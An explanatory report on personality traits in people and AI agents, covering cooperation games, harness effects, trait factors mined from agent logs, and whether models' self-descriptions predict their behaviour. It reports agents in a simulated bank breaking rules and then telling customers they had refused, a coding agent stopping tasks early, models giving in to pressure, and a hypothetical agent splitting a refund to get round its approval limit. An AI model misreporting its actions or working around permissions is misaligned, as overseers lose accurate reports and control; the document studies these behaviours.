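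Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups that differed in one characteristic but were otherwise similar, and had them play repeated games. More intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run, especially when a quick gain would bring later losses. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also affected cooperation, but only temporarily. So someone who steadily cooperates with a colleague may have worked out that cooperating benefits them, and we can't infer that they care about the colleague.

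Thielmann and colleagues found that HEXACO agreeableness predicted cooperation better in repeated dilemmas than in single ones, as one would expect if the trait concerns forgiveness. But only four studies of repeated dilemmas had measured it.

### Do small stakes show real conduct?

In the paid study by Zhao and colleagues, players of the dictator game split one dollar with an anonymous stranger. Their choices may be a poor guide to how they would treat a business partner or a sick parent. The researchers partly agree. They suggest that such impersonal games measure manners more than concern for others, which could explain why compassion predicted so little.

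Paying players seems to make little difference to which traits matter. Thielmann and colleagues compared paid and imaginary games for 28 traits and found a clear difference for only three (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), which were all more strongly linked with selfishness when the money was imaginary. But the paid games used small sums, and large sums may have a different effect. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games with very high stakes in India for a 2011 study, and players hardly ever refused even low offers, since refusing could cost them months of wages.

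Behaviour in the games is fairly stable. People's choices correlate about 0.7 to 0.8 when they play the same game again, and about 0.4 between different games, which is much higher than for tasks that measure attitudes to risk. The games therefore measure some lasting difference between people, though it might only be a difference in how they play games.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) studied Brazilian fishermen who shared a fishing ground, and found that those who contributed more in a public goods game also exploited the ground less in their daily work. But Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared people's choices in several games with their social behaviour in the field and in the past, and found that the games explained both poorly. The results may differ because the fishermen's game closely resembled their work.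 If so, games may help predict behaviour in situations with the same structure but be a poor measure of general kindness.

### Are agreeable people more ethical?

Michael Wilmot and Deniz Ones (2022) reviewed 142 meta-analyses of how questionnaire scores for agreeableness relate to life outside the laboratory, covering more than 1.9 million people. Higher agreeableness was associated with more desirable outcomes on 93 per cent of 275 variables, with an average correlation of 0.16. Agreeable people tended to invest in relationships, work well in teams and follow social norms. They also put less emphasis on results, for example by setting fewer goals for themselves and rating other people's performance more leniently.

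It is tempting to conclude that agreeable people make more ethical decisions. But leniency towards one person can harm another. Suppose Grace manages a hospital ward, and a nurse who often leaves patients unattended asks her for a glowing reference. The reference is worth 20 to him and will cost his future patients 50 in total. If Grace puts a weight of 0.5 on everyone, writing it is worth

0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15

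and she refuses. If she puts 0.8 on the nurse, who is standing in front of her, and 0.2 on patients she will never meet, it is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6

and she writes it. The average of her two weights is 0.5 in both cases. What matters is how she divides her concern, and a game with only one recipient can't measure that.

Some evidence suggests that agreeable people give in to whoever is present. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) contacted 66 people who had taken part in a fake television game show, modelled on Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a host told them to give another contestant electric shocks. People who were more agreeable or more conscientious had been willing to give stronger shocks. The sample was small, and the researchers measured personality eight months after the show, so the result needs repeating. But it would make sense if agreeableness includes a reluctance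 to upset the person giving the instructions.

Honesty-humility predicts cheating better than agreeableness does. Daniel Heck and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies in which 5,002 people could lie for money without anyone being able to prove it. People higher in honesty-humility lied less. So did people higher in Big Five agreeableness, but agreeableness added nothing to the prediction once honesty-humility was known. Those people lied for their own benefit, though, while Grace would gain nothing from the reference except an easier conversation. To find out which trait would lead her to refuse, researchers would need a task in which a lie helps one person, harms another and gains the liar nothing.

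## What counts as a trait in an AI system

It is less clear who or what has a trait when an AI system acts than when a person does. If Grace refuses to write the reference, she is clearly the one who refused. But suppose a bank uses a language model to deal with customers. One trained model answers thousands of people at once, in a character its developer gave it, inside a harness the bank built. If it turns down a customer who wants a late refund, the tendency to refuse could belong to the trained model, the character, that one conversation, or the model and harness together.

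### What would have the trait?

Philosophers ask a similar question about minds. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to virtual entities, each tied to one conversation, and not to the abstract model or the hardware. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he rejects the model because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description fits it. He rejects the hardware because one chip can handle many conversations and one conversation can pass through several data centres.

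We can describe an AI system's traits without deciding whether it has a mind, but we still have to ask whether they hold across contexts. Beckmann and Butlin describe a persona as a coherent set of dispositions that depends on certain directions in the model's internal numerical states. In an experiment they review, a conversation kept asking the model Qwen 3 32B to focus on its own experience, and it gradually left its usual assistant persona and claimed to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin then took such a conversation and edited the numerical states stored from the model's earlier replies, without changing the trained model. They asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited version answered every time that it was a "ghost in the machine", while the edited version answered that it was a language model. This is a preliminary result from one model, but it suggests that some tendencies last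 only for part of a conversation, which makes them more like temporary states than traits.

The harness can matter too. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four models on 156 cases in a simulated bank, using five harnesses. In one, the model had to search for the bank's rules instead of being given them all. In another, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it took effect. Qwen3.8 Flash Next handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly with the reviewer, the highest of the four models, but 82.1 per cent when it had to search, the lowest. So whether this model follows rules better than the others depends on the harness.

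*MedicalHarness* (2026) proposes measuring the harness's effect by running every model in every harness and dividing the variation in scores among its sources. For Huyut's 20 averages, this method attributes about 25 per cent of the variation to the model, 33 per cent to the harness, and 42 per cent to particular combinations of the two and to chance. Much of that 42 per cent may be chance, since Huyut's test of whether harnesses affect models differently was inconclusive (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites a study of six models in which the harness explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in safety scores. Many of the errors in the simulated bank came from miscounting days, which is a lack of skill, not a disposition to break rules.

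A case from software engineering is closer to a trait. According to *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the model in the company's coding agent, Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished as if it were near the end of its context window (the amount of text it can process at once), even when it had plenty of room. Cognition then switched on a window of a million tokens (short pieces of text) but let the agent use only 200,000, which ended the early stopping without changing the model.

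In Tellegen's formula, a trait is a tendency to show reaction R under condition S. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tends to wrap up its work when little room seems to be left in its context window. The tendency belongs to the trained model, while the harness controls how often the condition arises. Similarly, someone who panics at deadlines still has that tendency in a job without deadlines. Anthropic advises developers whose harness saves or condenses earlier work to tell the model so, because otherwise it may try to finish early. *Lost in Context* reports that models can learn to solve long problems without giving up too soon, so training may be able to remove the tendency.

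It seems best to attribute a trait to a trained model only when the tendency recurs across tasks and harnesses, or when we can state the condition that brings it out. Otherwise the trait belongs to the model and harness together. A bank choosing an agent may need to know only how the two behave in combination.

### How to find traits in agents' records

The largest search for traits of this kind is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, by Zhao and colleagues (not the team that studied dictator games). They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They discarded unusable records, kept only models that had done at least two kinds of task, and took at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task and harness. This left 27,803 trajectories, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses.

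Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read all 947,383 steps in these records. It picked out up to three short quotes per step and labelled each as planning, reasoning, executing and so on, using ten groups of behaviour from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026). The labels gave 211 numerical measures, such as how often planning follows an evaluation. A word-counting program gave 107 more, such as the percentage of an agent's words that are "we" or similar.

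An agent might plan a lot only because its harness tells it to. To remove such effects, Zhao and colleagues modelled each measure as

overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

and subtracted the estimated task and harness effects. Suppose model A states a plan in 60 per cent of its steps and model B in 50 per cent, but A ran in a harness that raises planning by 20 points. After the adjustment A has 40 and B has 50, so B is the one that plans more. To estimate the 20 points, researchers need several models that have used the same harness, so the team dropped harnesses that had run only one model. They also estimated the model effects at the same time. Otherwise a harness used mostly by models that plan a lot would seem to cause planning.

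The adjustment subtracts the same amount for every model. If a harness makes one model plan more and leaves another unchanged, part of that difference stays in the data and can look like a trait.

Each measure then had to pass three tests.

- **Stability within a task.** The team split each model's trajectories on a task into random halves and correlated the averages of the two halves. The reliability, after the Spearman-Brown correction, had to be at least 0.7. Of the 318 measures, 179 passed.
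- **Consistency across tasks.** Models that score higher than others on web tasks, say, should also score higher on coding tasks. The average correlation between pairs of tasks had to be at least 0.3, which left 118 measures.
- **Differences between models.** At least 10 per cent of the remaining variation had to lie between models and not between trajectories of the same model. This left 79 measures, 31 of actions and 48 of words.

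The team based the second test's threshold of 0.3 on Mischel's ceiling for people. But his figure was for single acts, and the measures here are averages over many trajectories, so the test is more lenient than it sounds. Most of the surviving measures would have passed a stricter test. For example, the share of planning among an agent's labelled behaviours had an average correlation of 0.52 between tasks. But only 24 per cent of the variation in this share was between models, so one run by a model can differ a lot from the next. Fleeson found much the same in people.

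### Six factors

Factor analysis reduced the 31 measures of actions to two factors and the 48 measures of words to four. The team named the factors afterwards. The table's last two columns show each factor's correlation with the models' task success rate and release date.

| Factor | What raises the score | Highest model | Lowest model | Success | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating a plan at most steps, and again after evaluating, reflecting or deciding | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
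| Deliberate | Analysing what has just happened before acting, and again afterwards | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Full sentences with many articles and pronouns, and few numbers or long words | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | "We", "you", "please" and "thanks", and few uses of "I" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Qwen3.6 27B | −0.31 | −0.68 |
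| Energetic | Phrases such as "let me check" and "great", and few adjectives | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.20 | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | "Not", "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.11 | −0.06 |

To check that the factors didn't depend on one kind of task, Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind each time. The planful and deliberate factors stayed almost the same each time. The absolutist factor was the least stable. It changed a great deal without the software engineering tasks and had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks.

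The published scores also list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, under two names that probably refer to the same model, which provides an unplanned check on their consistency. On the first five factors, the two entries differ by between 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations. Two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1 on average, so the scores seem to measure something about the model, though not very precisely. On the trait "absolutist", one entry scores 2.38 and the other −0.66, so these scores are a poor basis for calling any particular model absolutist.

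The team also gave the models a Big Five questionnaire. The average absolute correlation between the factors and the models' answers was only 0.11, and no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Energetic correlated 0.07 with extraversion, and planful correlated 0.12 with conscientiousness. Of the pairs the team expected to match, responsible and agreeableness had the strongest correlation, but it was negative (−0.20). The models' answers may be a poor guide to their behavior. The pairs may also be poor matches, since a person's agreeableness isn't normally measured by how often they write "we" in their work notes.

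### Wording and conduct

Four of the six factors describe only how an agent writes. "Responsible" is the most misleading name, because someone choosing an agent to handle payments would want a responsible one. A high score means that the agent writes "we" and "please", whether or not it checks the account number. Newer models score much lower on this factor, which means that they write less like a colleague, not that they have become less reliable.

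Huyut gives a good reason not to infer what an agent does from what it says. In 26 per cent of the cases where an agent broke a rule, it also sent the customer a message denying the action it had just taken, so anyone reading only the messages would have recorded a correct refusal. The analysis was exploratory and used two language models as judges, with a human check, but the rule-breaking itself was identified from the log of actions.

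Planful and deliberate are closer to behavior, but they too are based on quotes from the agent's writing. The labels are also fairly unreliable. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, the pooled agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The person found planning in 11 steps and GPT-OSS-120B found it in 22. Random mistakes would mostly average out over nearly a million steps, but a consistent mistake would not. If GPT-OSS-120B tends to label "now I'll open the file" as a plan, models that write such sentences will look planful whether or not they plan.

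A model could also plan in reasoning that the log doesn't record. This could help explain why most of OpenAI's models score below average on planful, since OpenAI generally doesn't show users their full reasoning. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason separately before answering, scores −1.10, and the two GPT-OSS models, whose reasoning anyone running them can record, score −1.28 and −1.71.

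### Does planning help agents succeed?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids success. The correlation of 0.38 is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

One reason is that the models are not independent. The published scores cover 78 models from only 11 developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. All nine of Alibaba's Qwen models and all six of Moonshot's Kimi models score above average on planful, while 15 of OpenAI's 18 models score below average. The developer accounts for about half of the variation in planful scores, when chance alone would produce about 13 per cent. A correlation of 0.38 would be very unlikely to arise by chance among 78 independent models, but among 11 a correlation would have to exceed 0.60 to be statistically significant. The effective number of independent models is somewhere between 11 and 78.

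Newer training could also produce both planning and success. Planning correlates 0.42 with release date, so if success correlated 0.6 with release date, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.42, or 0.25, between planning and success. To produce the full observed correlation of 0.38, success would have to correlate 0.9 with release date, which seems too high. But release date only roughly indicates how a developer trained a model, so better training could explain more of the correlation than release date does.

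The measure of success also has problems. It is each model's average over whatever tasks it happened to do, without adjusting for task and harness. The harness can make a large difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of one set of software tasks in one harness and 34 per cent in another. Zhao and colleagues also balanced successful and failed runs where they could when choosing their sample. If they calculated the averages from that sample, the balancing would hide some of the real differences in success.

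A better test would compare runs by the same model on the same task in the same harness to see whether the runs with more planning succeed more often. Even then, an agent might plan less because it was already stuck. Researchers could avoid this problem by telling the agent to plan at every step in a randomly chosen set of runs.

### Temperament and propensity

Other researchers have chosen the traits first and then designed tasks to measure them. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) scores ten small models on four "temperament" axes: reactivity (how much a model's answers change when irrelevant context changes), compliance, sociality and resilience under stress. Jeong defines the agent as the model together with its settings, but tested each model with only one minimal set of settings.

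The most useful part of the design is a check on ability. Jeong measures compliance by first testing whether a model can follow an instruction, and then whether it does so when the instruction conflicts with its default behavior. Without the first test, a model that can't count sentences would look disobedient when told to write exactly three.

A model that follows instructions well may still hold its position when a user disagrees with it. Jeong asked models for an opinion, such as whether remote work is more productive than office work, and then disagreed with them five times, with increasing pressure. Gemma 2 changed its position on every topic. Qwen3 changed its position on none, yet it was the best at following instructions about format, so calling it "compliant" would be misleading. Across the nine models with instruction training, the correlation between giving in to disagreement and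 following format instructions was 0.002. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.67, so it is too early to call the two behaviors independent. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar split between two other small models, although it applied the pressure to factual answers instead of opinions.

Jeong scored most of the answers by looking for keywords, so the problem with "responsible" applies here too. The sociality score depends partly on phrases such as "hope this helps". The scoring rules' example of a reversed opinion is a model switching from the claim that remote work is more productive to the claim that office work has advantages, but someone could easily believe both.

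Another group of researchers uses "propensity" for what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that adding propensities to measures of capability improves predictions of a system's performance. More capability usually helps, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. An agent that is very averse to risk may never delete the old files it was asked to clear, and one that isn't averse enough may delete the wrong ones. Early work on this approach covered only four propensities, one of which was a preference for red over blue. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) aims to provide a general set so that researchers don't have to invent new ones for each problem.

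### Putting a price on a trait

None of this work shows that a factor such as "deliberate" changes what an agent chooses when it has to give something up. To find out, researchers could give agents 40 steps to fix as many faults in a program as possible, with a point for each fault fixed and a penalty for each new one introduced. After every fix, an agent could spend some of its steps on a check. Researchers could vary the number of steps a check takes from one to five and find the highest number at which each agent still chooses to check.

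If deliberateness is a trait that affects choices, models that score high on it in other tasks should keep running checks when each check uses more resources. The researchers would have to make this prediction in advance, use several harnesses, compare models from the same developer, and make sure that every model can run the check and use the result. To show that deliberateness causes the choice, they would then have to make one model more deliberate without changing its abilities and see whether it runs more of these checks.

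The same method would work for the label "responsible". An agent in the simulated bank could finish sooner by skipping an identity check, and researchers could vary how much time that saves. If models that write "we" and "please" skip the check as often as other models do, the factor needs a different name.

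## Whether an AI model's description of itself predicts its choices

Before the bank lets a model handle refunds, it could ask the model to describe itself. A Big Five questionnaire with 44 statements fits into one message, while a test of how often a model gives in when someone disagrees can take more than a hundred messages. Researchers can also compare the model's answers with those of the many people who have filled in the same questionnaire.

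A model's answers about its own personality help predict its choices only if those answers depend on something that also affects what the model does. This is a fairly reasonable assumption for people, because they can remember how they have behaved. A model in a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier ones, so its answers come from its training and the prompt. Training could teach a model to describe itself as careful without making it act carefully.

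Early studies mostly tested whether models gave consistent answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews this work, including a study that collected more than half a million answers from 18 models. Models had recognisable profiles, but critics found that some agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and that changing the order of the options could change a model's profile. Answers also became more socially desirable as a model saw more of the questions, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), an early comparison of models' stated values with their actions, reported alignment rates mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.653 for the best model, GPT-4o mini.

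### Consistent answers, unpredictable behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation. Post-training seemed to make the models' self-descriptions more orderly. Big Five scores varied 40 per cent less in six of the models than in their versions from before post-training. The traits were also related much as they are in people, with self-regulation higher when conscientiousness was higher.

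The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology.

- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some cards win points and others lose them.
- **Sycophancy** (agreeing in order to please). The model answers a moral dilemma, sees someone disagree, and answers again.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then reviews its answers and rates its confidence again.
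- **Implicit bias.** The model matches names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".

"Honesty" here means knowing how much one knows. Owen could do well on this task and still shade his pilot data.

For most pairs of trait and task, research on people suggests which direction the link should take. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent, so the models' answers had at least some relation to their behaviour. But only 52 per cent of the significant links went in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50. If agreeableness goes with more sycophancy in one model and less in another, the bank can learn little from a model's questionnaire answers until it has also tested how that model behaves.

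The largest Qwen model did better, with 82 per cent of its links in the human direction, and was the only model clearly above chance. But with 12 models, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would stand out like this by luck.

Han and colleagues also gave the models persona prompts, some of which described an agreeable character. The runs with the agreeable persona were easy to identify from the questionnaire answers, but hard or impossible to identify from how often the model gave in to disagreement.

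### Asking about one particular act

These results may reflect the limits of the Big Five more than those of language models. Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on 11 models by asking much narrower questions.

The questions come from the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict specific acts. According to the theory, whether Sam will send three job applications on Friday depends mainly on whether he intends to. His intention depends in turn on whether he thinks it is worth doing (attitude), whether he feels that others expect it of him (subjective norm) and whether he thinks he can do it (perceived behavioural control). Each question specifies the act, its target, the context and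 the time. In people, intentions measured this way have a correlation of about 0.47 with behaviour.

Before a model plays the card game, researchers might use a Big Five item to ask whether it is cautious in general, or a narrower item to ask whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game.

Kocielnik and colleagues wrote questions about two contrasting policies for each task, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. A model rated how strongly it endorsed one policy and then did the task, without instructions to act on its answers. The researchers scored how closely its behaviour matched the policy and correlated this score with its ratings over about 54 runs per model. The runs differed in which policy the questions described, in a short standing instruction and in random settings.

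A second experiment repeated the first, but with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The table gives the average correlations between answers and behaviour. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one experiment matched its behaviour in the other.

| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
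| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

In one conversation, the average over the three voluntary tasks was 0.40, which is within the usual range for people. (It is lower than the mean of the three rows because it includes a second measure for each task.) The best Big Five trait for each task reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Narrow questions did much better than broad ones, so the objection seems partly right.

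But the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because in every task except risk-taking, the runs fell into two clusters, one for each policy. Suppose a model gives one policy a 6 and the other a 3, and its behaviour fits the first policy better. All its runs then lie close to two points, and a line fits any two points perfectly. The correlation will be high even if the ratings don't predict how runs under the same policy differ. So it mostly shows that the model's behaviour better matched the policy it had endorsed more, which is useful to know but closer to one observation per model than to 54.

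Risk-taking had the smallest correlation of the three but probably the most convincing one. Even among runs with the same policy, the model tended to follow the policy more closely when it endorsed it more strongly. When the researchers matched runs with the same settings and compared how much the answers and the behaviour changed between policies, the correlation rose to 0.46. The same check on sycophancy gave a correlation of −0.02.

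The negative correlation for implicit bias has a simpler explanation than the one Kocielnik and colleagues suggest, which is that models that endorse unbiased sorting more strongly have more stereotyped associations. The models endorsed unbiased sorting more than quick, intuitive sorting, but their associations were stereotyped whichever policy the questions described. Their behaviour therefore matched the policy they endorsed less, which is enough to make the correlation negative. When the researchers compared the models' averages, they found practically no relationship between intention and bias. A model's stated intention to avoid stereotypes was poor evidence that it would avoid them, but a stronger intention wasn't a sign of more bias.

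### A lasting cause or an earlier answer

Suppose Tom tells a colleague at lunch that he never gives in to pressure, and an hour later he refuses to change his mind in a meeting. He may be stubborn, which would explain both what he said and what he did. Or he may not be especially stubborn but want to live up to what he said at lunch. To find out, we would have to see him in a meeting on a day when he hadn't already talked about how he handles pressure.

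A language model's questionnaire answers can affect its later choices in the same conversation, because they are part of the text it continues. Researchers can easily remove this effect by testing the choices in a new conversation. If the answers still match the behaviour, both probably depend on something lasting, such as the model's training. If the match disappears, the questionnaire text was probably producing it.

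Sycophancy is the clearest case. When the conversation began with questions about using independent judgement, the models changed their answers to the dilemmas in almost none of the runs. They changed 43 per cent of their answers when it began with questions about deferring to others, and 55 per cent when there was no questionnaire. A safety team that asked a model about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same conversation could therefore conclude that the model was very independent when the questions had only prompted it to act that way.

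Filling in the Big Five questionnaire also changed how models behaved later in the same conversation, although the questionnaire mentions none of the tasks and the answers did not predict the behaviour. After filling it in, models gave in to disagreement in 17 per cent of cases instead of 55, and turned over an average of 13 cards instead of 9.

It isn't clear whether the models were following their own answers or just the wording of the questions. Researchers could test this by keeping the questions but replacing the model's answers with opposite ones before the task. If its behaviour changed with the answers, the model would be following what it appeared to have said; otherwise, the questions alone would be having the effect.

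For risk-taking, the weak correlation (0.12) between models' answers and their behaviour in separate conversations may partly reflect noise. The answers correlated only 0.23 from one conversation to another, and the behaviour 0.41. By the attenuation formula, even perfectly linked answers and behaviour would then have correlated at only about 0.31. This estimate is rough because only one of the two measures of behaviour followed a questionnaire.

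Honesty is the best candidate for a lasting cause, but its average correlation of 0.53 depends heavily on three models: Llama 3.3 70B (0.97), Qwen 235B (0.95) and Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.86). Seven of the others had correlations of 0.15 or less. Averaging all the models except these top three in the same way gives roughly 0.15. Over all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 across two, so a close match between a model's self-description and its choices does not always carry over to another conversation.

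### Stable characters

The separate conversations might also have failed because only random settings and a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" connected them. To give the models a more definite identity, Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 persona prompts, including one for a former Olympic discus thrower and one for a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians.

The personas made the self-descriptions more repeatable. A model's openness scores from matching runs correlated only 0.01 between conversations without personas, so the differences between runs were noise, but the correlation was 0.61 with them. Yet none of the nine models that had failed in separate conversations succeeded with personas, and the average correlation for honesty fell.

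This counts against the idea that a stable character is enough to make a model's words and behaviour match. It is weaker evidence about what personas can do in general, because being a "former Olympic discus thrower" implies little about how someone would play a card game. The agreeable persona in the earlier study was more relevant to the behaviour tested, sycophancy, but its effect was also small and inconsistent.

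### Does human vocabulary cause the gap?

Questions about planned behaviour are narrower than the Big Five, but psychologists designed both for people. Contreras instead wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Factor analysis of the answers produced five factors, and scores on each were highly reliable.

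To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them on the same five characteristics. Three language models rated all 2,500.

| Factor | What a high score means | Correlation of self-reports with people's ratings | Correlation of self-reports with language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages with the request | 0.18 | 0.53 |
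| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Boldness | Gives original and confident opinions | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity | Adds introductions, disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The models' self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings of the models. People's self-ratings agree only moderately with other people's ratings of them, but more closely than the models' did. The comparison is loose because studies of people cover different traits, but it suggests that models describe themselves less accurately than people do.

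Verbosity was the only trait on which the models' self-reports partly matched people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.40. That is fairly good, because people's ratings of verbosity were unreliable and even perfect self-reports could have correlated only about 0.56 with them. But with 25 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also had little relationship with how many words the models wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

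The bank wants to know what the model will refuse, so the result for guardedness matters more to it. People's ratings were most reliable on this factor, so the models did differ in how cautious they seemed, but their self-descriptions gave no useful indication of which were more cautious. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

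These results also weaken the objection that broad traits can't be expected to predict single acts. The researchers judged each model on an average of several responses, and Epstein showed that averages should be easier to predict. But the items were fairly general, and the study used only four requests for each factor. It therefore shows that vocabulary designed for language models isn't enough to make their self-descriptions match their behavior, though narrower questions in the same vocabulary might still work.

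The last column could be misleading. If the bank had used language models as judges, it might have concluded that self-reported responsiveness predicted behaviour well, although people who read responses from the same set saw little connection. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just statistically significant and the largest of five, so it may not hold up. But language models could share ideas about what a helpful assistant is like, which could affect both how they describe themselves and how they rate each other.

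### Scenarios instead of tasks

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from personality questionnaires into requests for advice, which resemble the questionnaires more closely than card games or moral dilemmas do. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, but all ten people who judged the scenario preferred waiting.

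All 25 models in the study rated themselves below the middle of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in scenarios that divided people. These results can be consistent. A person could reasonably call herself cautious and still choose the bolder option in most close decisions, because she has already ruled out the reckless options. A stronger reason to doubt the models' self-ratings is that they often failed to predict which models would recommend impulsive actions more often than others.

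*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for values and included people. Ten models and 47 people filled in a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security and achievement, then chose between actions in scenarios based on Reddit posts. The values they endorsed correlated only modestly with the values their choices reflected, and the correlation was not much higher for the people (0.41) than for the models (0.32).

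But these correlations compare only ten values with each other, so a correlation of 0.32 could easily be due to chance. They also don't show whether a questionnaire can distinguish one model from another. In this study it could hardly have done so, because the models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The models' average choices also correlated 0.99 with people's average choices. Perhaps some options sounded more sensible than others, regardless of what the chooser valued.

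### When a self-report is evidence about a choice

A model's self-report is good evidence about a later choice if the question describes that kind of choice and the same model's answers have already predicted such choices in separate conversations. Testers should check those choices in a record of the model's actions or have people judge them. If the questions and the task will always appear in the same conversation in real use, they should also appear together in the test.

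A bank could ask a model whether it would refuse a late refund to a customer who kept insisting, and repeat the question under several versions of the model's instructions. It could then run new conversations with simulated customers under each version and check the refund log. If the versions that produced firmer answers also produced more correct refusals, the bank would have some reason to trust this model's answers about late refunds, but not its answers about identity checks.

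This removes much of the appeal of questionnaires, because the bank has to run the more laborious full test before it can rely on the model's answers. Afterwards, it could ask the question again whenever it changed the instructions, and repeat the full test if the answer changed. An unchanged answer would be only weak evidence that the model's behaviour had stayed the same. In the sycophancy task, the models described their intentions fairly similarly in both experiments (a correlation of 0.59), but the behaviour of several models nearly reversed.

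The question might be more useful to the bank as a reminder to the model than as a measurement. Models that had just answered questions about independent judgement almost never gave in to disagreement, so asking a few such questions at the start of each conversation might make the bank's model firmer. The bank would also have to check that the model still changed its answer when a customer was right.

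## Ways to give an AI system a disposition

If a few questions about independent judgement can make a model firmer for the rest of a conversation, developers can change how a model behaves just by changing what it reads. They can also train it or alter its internal states while it runs. Whichever method the bank uses, it must first specify exactly what the agent should do.

### Why "be persistent" is a poor instruction

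Suppose the bank tells its agent to be persistent. The agent tries to refund a customer £300, but the payments system times out. The agent waits, tries again and gets through, as the bank hoped. The system then rejects the refund because the agent may not approve more than £100. A persistent agent might get around this limit by splitting the refund into three payments of £100.

Neither the word "persistent" nor the stopping rule from Ines's case distinguishes between these obstacles. The rule could treat a refusal only as a lower chance of success or a higher cost, so an agent that followed it would bypass a refusal whenever success was valuable enough. The bank needs a limit that holds however valuable success would be.

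Besides the condition and reaction in Tellegen's formula, a usable specification should say how strong the reaction should be and where it must stop.

| | After a technical failure | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A command times out, crashes or can't find a file | A person, a rule or an access control withholds permission |
| Response | Look for the cause and try another method | Stop and report what happened |
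| Strength | Try up to three alternatives | Stop at the first refusal |
| Limit | Use only existing access, and check that a payment failed before repeating it | Don't seek another route to the same result, but carry on with unrelated parts of the task |

Some cases will still be unclear. "Access denied" could mean that the agent's password has expired or that someone decided to keep it out. The bank could tell the agent to treat all such messages as refusals, though this would lead to some unnecessary reports. The limit matters because the persistence that gets a model through technical failures can also lead it to work around restrictions, as illustrated in OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-horizon models, which work on one task for long periods.

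The bank could then use any of these methods to give the agent the disposition.

| Method | What it changes | How long it lasts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | The text the model reads | While the text remains in the context window | Later text overrides it |
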